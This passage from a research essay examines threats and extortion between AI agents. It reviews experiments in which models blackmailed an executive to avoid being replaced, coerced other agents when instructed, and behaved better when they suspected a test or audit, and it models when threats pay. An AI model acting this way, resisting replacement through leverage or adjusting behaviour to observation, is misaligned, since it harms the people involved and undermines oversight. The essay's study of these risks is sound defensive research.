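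Threats were only part of the pressure. The two Claude models expressed a threat in just 21 of about 4,460 coercion runs across all the settings, yet their scores changed much like those of the other models. Sonnet 4.6 also resisted models that were only trying to persuade it, and those models' scores fell in five of the six pairings. Sonnet 4.6 seems to resist hard bargaining whether or not it includes a threat.

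### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Threats also worked poorly in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their action didn't have to match their declared intention.

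The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. They de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level moves, which included threats and demonstrations. Once a model had used a nuclear weapon, opponents de-escalated less than 20% of the time.

Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession, but no model ever chose one of them. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of the actions taken. Otherwise, models de-escalated by using less force rather than by giving the other side what it wanted. Judging whether the threats had any effect would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened.

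Credible threats led to de-escalation only slightly more often than empty ones. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, so its opponents learned to discount them. Claude made only 34 and followed through more reliably, but its threats led to de-escalation 29% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2. When Claude played a copy of itself and each side found the other highly credible, the game escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn. Doubting a threat could be just as dangerous. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs, shortly before a nuclear attack defeated it.

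The game discouraged concessions. Each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. The prompts gave the leaders personalities, describing one as cunning and prone to dramatic gestures, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challengers. A model that never conceded was playing its part well, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would respond as a company's purchasing agent.

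GPT-5.2's behavior also changed with the framing of the game. Without a deadline, it showed restraint and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change, but GPT-5.2's abilities were the same throughout.

A single run may not show how a model usually responds. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in nuclear-policy scenarios and repeated every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. The models may have been judging what would suit North Korea's position,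 or imitating how they expected it to act.

### Negotiation between stronger and weaker models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models at three levels of capability in supply-chain bargaining, where the parties had private information. More capable models created more value for the two sides to share, but how the sides divided it depended largely on which company had made each model. The typical bargaining style of a company's models could outweigh a difference in capability. If capability helped a model to extort, one might expect stronger models to take more from weaker ones in ordinary negotiations like these. The weaker models did account for most of the agreements that the study classed as unsafe.

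Knowing what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a better deal either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some negotiating models what their partners wanted. The models recognized these preferences early and described them accurately, but did not reliably get more for themselves. They often responded to what the partner valued without asking for something they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Requiring a model to state what it wanted for each concession made its individual offers look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient. An extorter with the same weakness might know what its target fears and still demand too much or too little.

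*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time it had, and found that most models also made poor use of a strong position. Sellers with poor alternatives and little time still opened with very high prices. OpenAI's o4-mini, playing a buyer, conceded most when it had the advantage. Only GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, held firmer in a strong position than in a weak one.

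So a stronger model can help produce a better deal without taking a larger share of it. None of the three studies attributes a stronger model's results to threats, and in the last one even time pressure did not have its expected effect. But these were bargains over gains from trade, and a model that haggles badly might still exploit a target with a lot to lose.

### Models that make threats

Some models threaten readily when told to. In the review settings of Smith and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 expressed threats in every coercion run and GPT-5.4 in 71%. Gemini, Grok and Kimi K2.6 also used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named employee in 64% to 91% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 refused the instruction to coerce in 95% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 26%, and the other four models in at most 3%.

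Models have also attempted blackmail without being told to. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. Each model managed a fictional company's email, where it found an executive's plan to replace it that afternoon and evidence that he was having an affair. Five leading models, each from a different company, tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs. None of them tried blackmail when nobody planned to replace them.

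The scenario left the models few other options. In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. Salib expects that without those emails, many models would have tried persuasion first. The rates therefore don't measure how often the models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

A 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, tested whether the prospect of an audit would discourage harmful behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 a similar scenario, with instructions giving the probability of an audit as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.95. Harmful behaviour fell as the stated probability rose, by 18 to 49 percentage points depending on the model. The models also discussed the probability more in their reasoning.

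This matters because refusal deters only extorters that respond to expected costs. Suppose half of all targets pay the supplier in the running example, so it gains 4 per threat on average. If an audit would cost it 20, threats become unprofitable once the probability of an audit passes 20%. A refusal policy also makes threats unprofitable by reducing the share that succeed to below one in six. An extorter that ignored a high risk of an audit would probably ignore a high risk of refusal too, but at least some of these models took the audit risk into account.

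The two risks differ, however, because an audit can punish even a threat that succeeds, while refusal only makes threats fail. A notice about audits also reminds the model that its employer would disapprove. That reminder may have its own effect, though it would not easily explain why higher probabilities worked better. To test refusal more directly, researchers could tell the model how often this executive gives in to blackmail and check whether it makes fewer threats when told "almost never".

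In other versions of the experiment, the researchers told the models that harmful behaviour would lead to layoffs among engineers or the deactivation of other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but did not consistently change their behaviour. A target therefore can't assume that harm to someone else will deter an extorter.

Newer models misbehave at very different rates. In *AM-Bench* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2% of cases, GPT-5.5 in about 4%, Grok 4.20 in 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62%. These figures are averages over a set of tests for misconduct by AI agents, not for blackmail alone. Because developers differ so much, comparing one company's strong model with another's weak one is a poor way to judge the effect of capability.

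The three sizes of GPT-5.4 allow a fairer comparison. The full model misbehaved in 12.5% of cases, the mini version in 14.3% and the nano version in 18.5%. But the smaller versions behaved well in more than half of all cases without recognising anything improper to avoid, compared with 19% for the full model. Some of their good behaviour may have come from overlooking the opportunity to misbehave, and good behaviour of that kind would disappear as a model improved.

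### Refusal without strategy

A model can refuse threats because its developers trained it to resist pressure, without considering what extorters will learn from its refusal. Whether it considers this hardly matters if extorters can see that the model always refuses. It matters more when a demand doesn't look like a threat, or when refusing is a mistake.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models that resist blunt pressure will also resist subtler pressure. In the ordinary tests, Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests immediately and kept refusing however the tester reworded them. The more realistic tests placed the harmful part inside routine work for a plausible employer, or built up to it gradually. Sonnet 4.6 clearly complied in 19 of these conversations, up from 4 in the ordinary tests, often after noting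 the problem in its own reasoning. Opus 4.8 clearly complied in 6, up from 3. The tests used requests rather than threats, but an extorter could try the same approach by presenting a demand as a revised invoice.

The surrogate-goal experiment of Oesterheld and colleagues can't settle how models would choose to respond, because its prompts told them when to yield.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Salib reports that the models in the 2025 experiment blackmailed less often when they thought the situation was fake. The audit study checked this by telling models that the scenario was an evaluation. Opus 4 behaved much as before and R1 improved somewhat, while Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour fell to the level it showed under a high probability of an audit. The audit notice may therefore have worked on Sonnet 4 partly by leading it to suspect a test.

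Suspicion that a threat is fictional could also distort a target model's behaviour. The model would see no risk in refusing, so it may refuse more readily than it would if its principal's money were at stake. Smith and colleagues did not control for this.

### A test that would isolate capability

No study so far seems to have varied the target's capability while holding the threat and the target's training fixed. Smith and colleagues come closest, since their three targets faced the same six extorters. Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable target, was also the firmest in the scheduling task. But the targets come from different companies, and the models from Sonnet 4.6's company were also the least willing to make threats, so the company's training may explain both Sonnet 4.6's firmness and its models' reluctance to threaten.

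A better test would use several sizes of model from one family, or a single model given different amounts of time to reason. In each run, the model would buy computing time for a company from the supplier in the running example. The supplier's messages would come from a fixed script, so the threat would be the same every time. The instructions would state that the company loses 10 by paying and 30 by refusing, and that the supplier studies its customers and threatens only those it expects to pay.

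The researchers would then change two things. They would word the same threat either bluntly or as polite business correspondence. In some runs, they would also replace the threat with a warning, by giving the supplier another customer who would pay more for the same computing time, so that it would gain by cutting off the service. Three kinds of target would respond differently:

| Target | Blunt threat | Polite threat | Blunt warning |
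|---|---|---|---|
| **Considers only the present demand** | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| **Refuses threats as a policy** | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| **Rejects threatening language** | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

If larger models moved from the first row to the second, greater capability would be making them harder to extort. If they moved to the third instead, they would appear harder to extort in most existing tests but would still be vulnerable to anyone who worded a threat politely.

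The researchers could also ask each model to choose its policy in advance, then send the threat anyway to see whether it keeps to that policy when paying is cheaper than refusing. They would need to repeat every case many times because models often change their answers. They would also need to place the threat within a long series of ordinary purchasing tasks and check whether the models that refused had identified it as a test.

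## How often threats would be carried out between AI agents

Nobody has measured how often AI agents threaten one another in ordinary use. Smith and colleagues knew of no earlier study of coercion between AI agents, and the extorters in their own study made threats because the researchers told them to. For now, researchers can only estimate how often agents would carry out threats by working through the steps that lead to an agent doing so, then roughly checking the estimate against the history of threats between states.

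### Three probabilities

Call it an encounter when an extorter meets a target and can choose whether to threaten it. The share of encounters that end in a carried-out threat is

P(threat) × P(refusal, once threatened) × P(execution, once refused).

The same ability can have opposing effects on how often threats are carried out. An extorter that learns to predict its targets avoids those that would refuse, so fewer of its threats are refused. But because its threats succeed more often, it may make more of them. An extorter that learns to commit itself to its threats is more likely to carry them out when a target refuses, but this may also frighten more targets into yielding.

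The rate of carried-out threats doesn't measure how much extortion there is. If every target yields, extorters threaten everyone and never have to carry out a threat, so the rate is zero even though each target loses 10 in every encounter of the running example. The rate is also zero if every target refuses and extorters know it, but then the targets lose nothing.

### How better prediction changes the rate

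Suppose half of targets always refuse and half always yield. The extorter carries out its threat whenever a target refuses. Before deciding whether to threaten, it judges which type the target is, and it is right with probability *a* for both types, where *a* = 0.5 means it is guessing.

A threat is worth making if the target yields with a probability above 1/6. Suppose yielders and refusers are equally common, and the extorter tells them apart with accuracy *a*. A target that looks like a yielder then yields with probability *a*, and one that looks like a refuser yields with probability 1 − *a*. Until *a* reaches 5/6, threatening even apparent refusers is worthwhile, because the extorter may have misread them. Everyone therefore receives a threat, and half of all encounters end in a carried-out threat, whether the extorter is guessing or is 80% accurate.

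When *a* is above 5/6, the extorter doesn't threaten apparent refusers. The only refusers it still threatens are those it mistakes for yielders, so the share falls to 0.5 × (1 − *a*), which is 5% at *a* = 0.9.

Now suppose that 90% of targets refuse. An extorter that can only guess makes no threats, because just one target in ten would pay. A better-informed extorter looks only at apparent yielders. They include a share 0.1*a* of all targets who really would yield, and a share 0.9(1 − *a*) who would not. Threatening them pays when

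10 × 0.1*a* > 2 × 0.9(1 − *a*),

which means when *a* is above about 0.64. Below that level nobody carries out any threats. Just above it, 32% of encounters end in a carried-out threat. The share then falls as 0.9 × (1 − *a*), to 27% at *a* = 0.7 and 9% at *a* = 0.9. Better prediction can therefore first raise the rate and then lower it.

The table gives the share of encounters that end in a carried-out threat, assuming that the extorter knows how common refusers are.

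| Targets that refuse | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **50%** | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| **80%** | 80% | 24% | 8% | 0.8% |
| **90%** | 0 | 27% | 9% | 0.9% |
| **99%** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| **All** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows that it can be dangerous when only some targets refuse. Against an extorter that guesses, more threats are carried out as more targets refuse, until more than five in six do and the extorter stops making threats. When 80% of targets refuse, the extorter gains an average of only 0.4 per encounter, while the targets lose 26.

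Targets may also switch between refusing and yielding in response to their losses. If half of them refuse and *a* is 0.9, a refuser loses 3 per encounter on average and a yielder loses 9, so yielders have a reason to start refusing. Once about 98% of targets refuse, extorters no longer gain from making threats, even with *a* at 0.9. If *a* is 0.7 instead, extorters threaten everyone. Refusers then lose 30 and yielders lose 10, so refusers have a reason to start yielding. Few threats end up being carried out in either case, because extorters stop making them in the first and targets stop refusing in the second.

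The figures also assume that the extorter carries out every threat that a target refuses. When 90% of targets refuse, this makes threats unprofitable, so an extorter that has to guess who will refuse makes none. With Schelling's method, it can make threats profitable again by carrying out only 40% of the refused ones. It then threatens everyone, and 36% of encounters end in a carried-out threat.

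### Private information, commitment and miscoordination

In all these cases, both sides would have preferred the extorter to drop the threat. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask whether very capable AI systems would avoid such losses without special help. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives part of their answer, a list of causes of conflict based on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states go to war. The main causes are private information, an inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, and miscoordination.

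Every carried-out threat in the table results from private information. The extorter knows that some targets will refuse but not which ones, and making threats is worthwhile if enough of the others give in. If a target could prove that it would refuse, the extorter would leave it alone.

An inability to commit can cause conflict even when both sides have complete information. In Clifton's example, two countries claim a holy site that cannot be divided. Both would rather draw lots than fight, but whoever loses the draw has no reason to accept the result. A country that expects its rival to grow stronger may also attack now, because the rival cannot bind itself to restraint later. Agents that can make binding promises could avoid both kinds of war.

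Extortion relies on a promise that the target will be spared if it pays. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that threats between states often fail because the target fears punishment even if it complies, and that making a threat more credible makes the promise to spare the target less credible. Suppose the target in the running example is sure that the supplier will cut it off if it refuses, but suspects that it may also be cut off after paying. If it puts the chance of that above two in three, paying no longer looks better than refusing. A supplier that could bind itself to spare those who pay would meet fewer refusals, so it would carry out fewer threats and extort more.

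Miscoordination is harder to remove, because credible commitments don't help the two sides in a commitment race if those commitments clash. Clifton suggests a series of conditional commitments, in which agents with incompatible demands move to a second bargaining procedure, then a third if that fails. This could reduce the damage, though like other fallbacks it may encourage the other side to demand more.

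### Preferences that favour conflict

Some agents may also lose less from conflict by their own standards. Clifton mentions spite, a taste for risk, and an unforgiving preference for endless punishment over an unwelcome settlement. Clifton thinks extreme versions, in which an agent loses nothing from conflict, are unlikely, but milder ones would worsen every other cause of conflict.

In the running example, a little spite can make threats profitable even when most targets refuse. If the supplier values each unit of the target's loss at a twentieth of a unit, the target's loss of 30 is worth 1.5 to it, and carrying out the threat leaves it only 0.5 worse off overall. It then profits if more than about 5% of targets yield. If 90% refuse, a supplier that cannot tell targets apart would now threaten everyone, and 90% of encounters would end in a carried-out threat. If the supplier values each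 unit of the target's loss at a fifteenth of a unit, carrying out the threat leaves it no worse off, so refusal cannot deter it.

Training could produce such preferences. If developers select agents for outperforming their opponents, an agent gains from any action that hurts the opponent more than itself. Carrying out the threat leaves the supplier 2 worse off and the target 30 worse off, so the supplier gains 28 relative to the target. An AI system that learns from human examples may also pick up human biases that make conflict more likely, even if the people concerned never endorsed them. Greater capability would not correct these preferences, since a capable agent pursues whatever it values.

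### When the helpful abilities arrive late

Clifton expects that advanced systems may become much better than people at proving their intentions and keeping promises. They could let others inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor that exists to carry out a treaty. But they may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do these things. Early systems may be unable to redesign themselves or examine an opponent's inner workings, which would leave them little better than people at proving intentions or keeping promises. Becoming transparent could also take too long for a system whose rivals are gaining on it. For the most complex agents, transparency may always take a lot of computation, because the only way to learn how willing such an agent is to fight may be to simulate what it would do.

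Partial progress could even increase overall losses because, as Clifton points out, more credible commitments might embolden agents to make more threats. In the running example, suppose half of all targets always refuse, and the rest pay only if they expect to lose more by refusing. While the second group puts the chance of execution below one in three, nobody pays, and an extorter has no reason to threaten. If the extorter becomes credible enough that this group puts the chance at 40%, they all pay, so it threatens everyone. If it does carry out 40% of refused threats, a fifth of all encounters end with a threat carried out. With fully credible commitments, the share rises to half. It falls again only if the extorter also gets better at recognising refusers.

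The people in charge might normally call off a threat that no longer made sense to carry out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that some commitments may be credible only if humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent. An extorter's threats would then be more credible, and also more likely to be carried out if refused, because people could no longer call them off.

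### Revealing information on conditions

Agents that refuse to give in to threats would seem to have good reason to prove it, but the proof may also reveal something else about them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries in dispute over territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second is weak or strong, and the second either accepts or goes to war.

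Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The second country wins a war 20% of the time if it is weak and 80% if it is strong, so it expects to get 10 from fighting if weak and 70 if strong. If the first country offers slightly over 70, it always avoids war but keeps only about 30. If it offers slightly over 10, a weak country accepts and the first country keeps about 90, but a strong country fights, and the first country expects to get 10 from the war. If the first country thinks there is a 30% chance that the second is strong, the low offer is worth about 66 to it on average, so it makes that offer, and they fight whenever the second country is strong.

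In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that its rival could then attack. The strong country keeps the inspectors out and the two go to war, even though both would have preferred to divide what they were fighting over, say 80 to 20.

Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this by letting each side reveal its information only if the other has already committed to using it for an agreed purpose. The strong country would open its bases to a rival that had committed to the 80–20 split and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, when agents can condition both their promises and their disclosures on one another's, any efficient outcome can be stable if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the others punish it. Agents that can only reveal information unconditionally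 can't always sustain these outcomes.

The theorem shows that a peaceful outcome is possible, but not that agents will settle on it rather than on another stable outcome. An efficient outcome can also include extortion. If agents that would yield to a threat reveal this and pay, while agents that would refuse reveal that and receive no threats, nobody carries out a threat, but those that yield still lose 10 each.

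### Checking another agent's code

All of this requires agents to verify each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's programs to agents with private information. These programs usually simulate one another but occasionally cooperate without doing so, which makes them slightly exploitable. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* adds that the scheme assumes programs can observe each other's randomisation probabilities directly and allows only a limited range of policies.

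A more basic difficulty is proving that the code an agent has shared is the code that governs its behaviour. Sharing code may also reveal private information before the other side has promised anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code but take no action outside, and they would report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. A target could use the box to show that it refuses threats without revealing what it most fears losing.

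The box would not help if the copies could not understand what they were reading. A neural network's commitments may lie in its millions or billions of numerical settings, with no line of code that states them. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained by separate developers could recognise each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also says that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical, and that their ways of making commitments are likely to be incompatible.

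Older methods also have weaknesses. *Conditional Recall* notes that contracts leave things out and cost money to enforce, that reputation works only if others monitor conduct accurately and the parties are patient, and that a mediator may have its own interests. Agents that meet only once, under names they can discard, could not rely on reputation. An extorter's estimate of who will refuse would then probably stay rough, and much of the damage in the table above occurs at middling levels of accuracy.

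### The record of threats between states

States have long made threats under similar uncertainty. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it did not. The target met the demand in full in 87 of them (41.4%). The table divides the cases in two ways. Its last column uses the earlier inequality to give the loss from carrying out a threat at which threats with that success rate would break even, if the demand were worth 10 and the threatener always followed through.

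| Threatening state | Threats | Full compliance | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 210 | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| **Spends more on its military than the target** | 163 | 36.2% | 5.7 |
| **Does not spend more** | 47 | 59.6% | 14.7 |
| **Has nuclear weapons when the target has none** | 33 | 18.2% | 2.2 |
| **Has no such advantage** | 177 | 45.8% | 8.4 |

Stronger states' threats succeeded less often. This may be partly because a state that loses little by fighting can benefit from making threats that usually fail, whereas a weak state should threaten only when it is fairly sure of success. The dataset contains only the threats that states chose to make, so we can't tell from it how well weak states would have done against the targets strong states chose. Sechser presents these as simple comparisons that don't control for other differences.

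Sechser's own explanation, in *Goliath's Curse* (2010), is that a target that gives in may get a reputation for yielding and invite further demands. A threatening state can make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much they need to offer. Suppose the target would lose 30 by refusing the supplier, and paying would bring it another 25 in later losses. It would then refuse a demand for 10, which would cost it 35 in total, but accept a demand for 4, which would cost it 29. A supplier that thinks the later losses are only 10 will ask for 10, be refused and have to carry out its threat.

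In line with this account, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) found that states were more willing to yield when the threatening state was less able to make new demands later. A powerful AI agent may likewise find it harder to make targets yield, because they have more reason to resist its first demand if it could easily make more, unless it can bind itself not to.

Sechser reviews several other explanations for why powerful states' threats fail in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Some scholars think that these states demand too much or trust too much in their military superiority. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that, because of drones, contractors and allies, using force now demands so little of the United States that its threats no longer show determination. She notes that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during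 the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser replies that there were only 19 cases, and that reclassifying three doubtful successes lowers the Cold War figure to 27%. He also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that is easy to carry out. In his view, targets rightly doubted that the United States was willing to bear the burden of a long ground war.

If Sechser is right, targets should readily believe an AI extorter that can carry out its threats with little effort from start to finish. Such an extorter would also have less reason to be selective about its threats. Both points suggest it would make more threats, and the second suggests targets would refuse more of them.

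States that visibly prepared to carry out their threats, by mobilising troops or holding manoeuvres, got full compliance in 50% of cases, compared with 12.5% for those that did not. An AI agent might achieve something similar by letting the target inspect its commitment.

The comparison has limits. Some of these demands were attempts to reverse aggression, such as the American demand in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait, and would not count as extortion if the default were the situation before the invasion. Partial compliance also counts as failure. The figures measure compliance, so they are weak evidence of how often states carried out the threats that failed. Some of those threats lapsed, such as the American threat against Iran after the US embassy in Tehran was seized in 1979.

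The few figures from AI agents come from different situations. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling task, coercion led to about 84 failed negotiations for every 100 in which the extorter won its preferred time. The ratio was somewhat higher, about 96 to 100, for agents told only to persuade, which won their preferred time in 36.3% of runs and ended with no meeting in 34.9%. Many of the failures that look like refused threats may therefore have come from ordinary hard bargaining.

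### Rare threats and severe ones

Even a low rate of carried-out threats could cause a lot of harm, because total harm also depends on how many encounters there are and how bad each carried-out threat is. States made about 2.5 threats a year in Sechser's dataset. Software agents could meet one another millions of times a day, and if 0.5% of a million encounters ended in a carried-out threat, that would be 5,000 carried-out threats.

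Carried-out threats can also become more severe as they become less frequent, because an extorter that can do more harm can make targets pay with a smaller chance of carrying out the threat. Suppose again that half of targets refuse whatever happens. A supplier that threatens everyone with a harm of 30 and carries out 40% of refused threats does so in 20% of encounters. If it threatens a harm of 300 and carries out 4% of refused threats, it does so in only 2% of encounters. The average harm from carried-out threats is 6 per encounter in both cases.

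The averages don't show whether any single loss is too large to recover from. A company might recover from several losses of 30 but not from one of 300. With a 2% chance per encounter, a target picked at random each time would have a 64% chance of suffering the larger loss at least once in 50 encounters. Because such a loss could be permanent, Clifton and others concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems worry even about threats that might be very rare.

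States have held back from carrying out their worst threats because of the consequences they would face themselves. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, examines more than 200 threats and finds that nuclear states were no more successful at making demands than other states. A threat to use nuclear weapons is not believable when the threatening state's survival is not at stake, because using them would do that state too much harm. An AI extorter may not face the same restraint. Deleting a company's records or publishing its secrets could ruin the company with almost no consequences for the extorter, which might act under a name that nobody could trace.

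Measures against extortion therefore need to be judged separately on how they affect the frequency and the severity of threats. A refusal policy that extorters know about makes threats less frequent but doesn't reduce their severity. A surrogate goal can make threats less severe, but it doesn't reduce how often they occur. Keeping backups, or limiting what any single agent can destroy, lowers *h* even against an extorter that ignores policies and goals.
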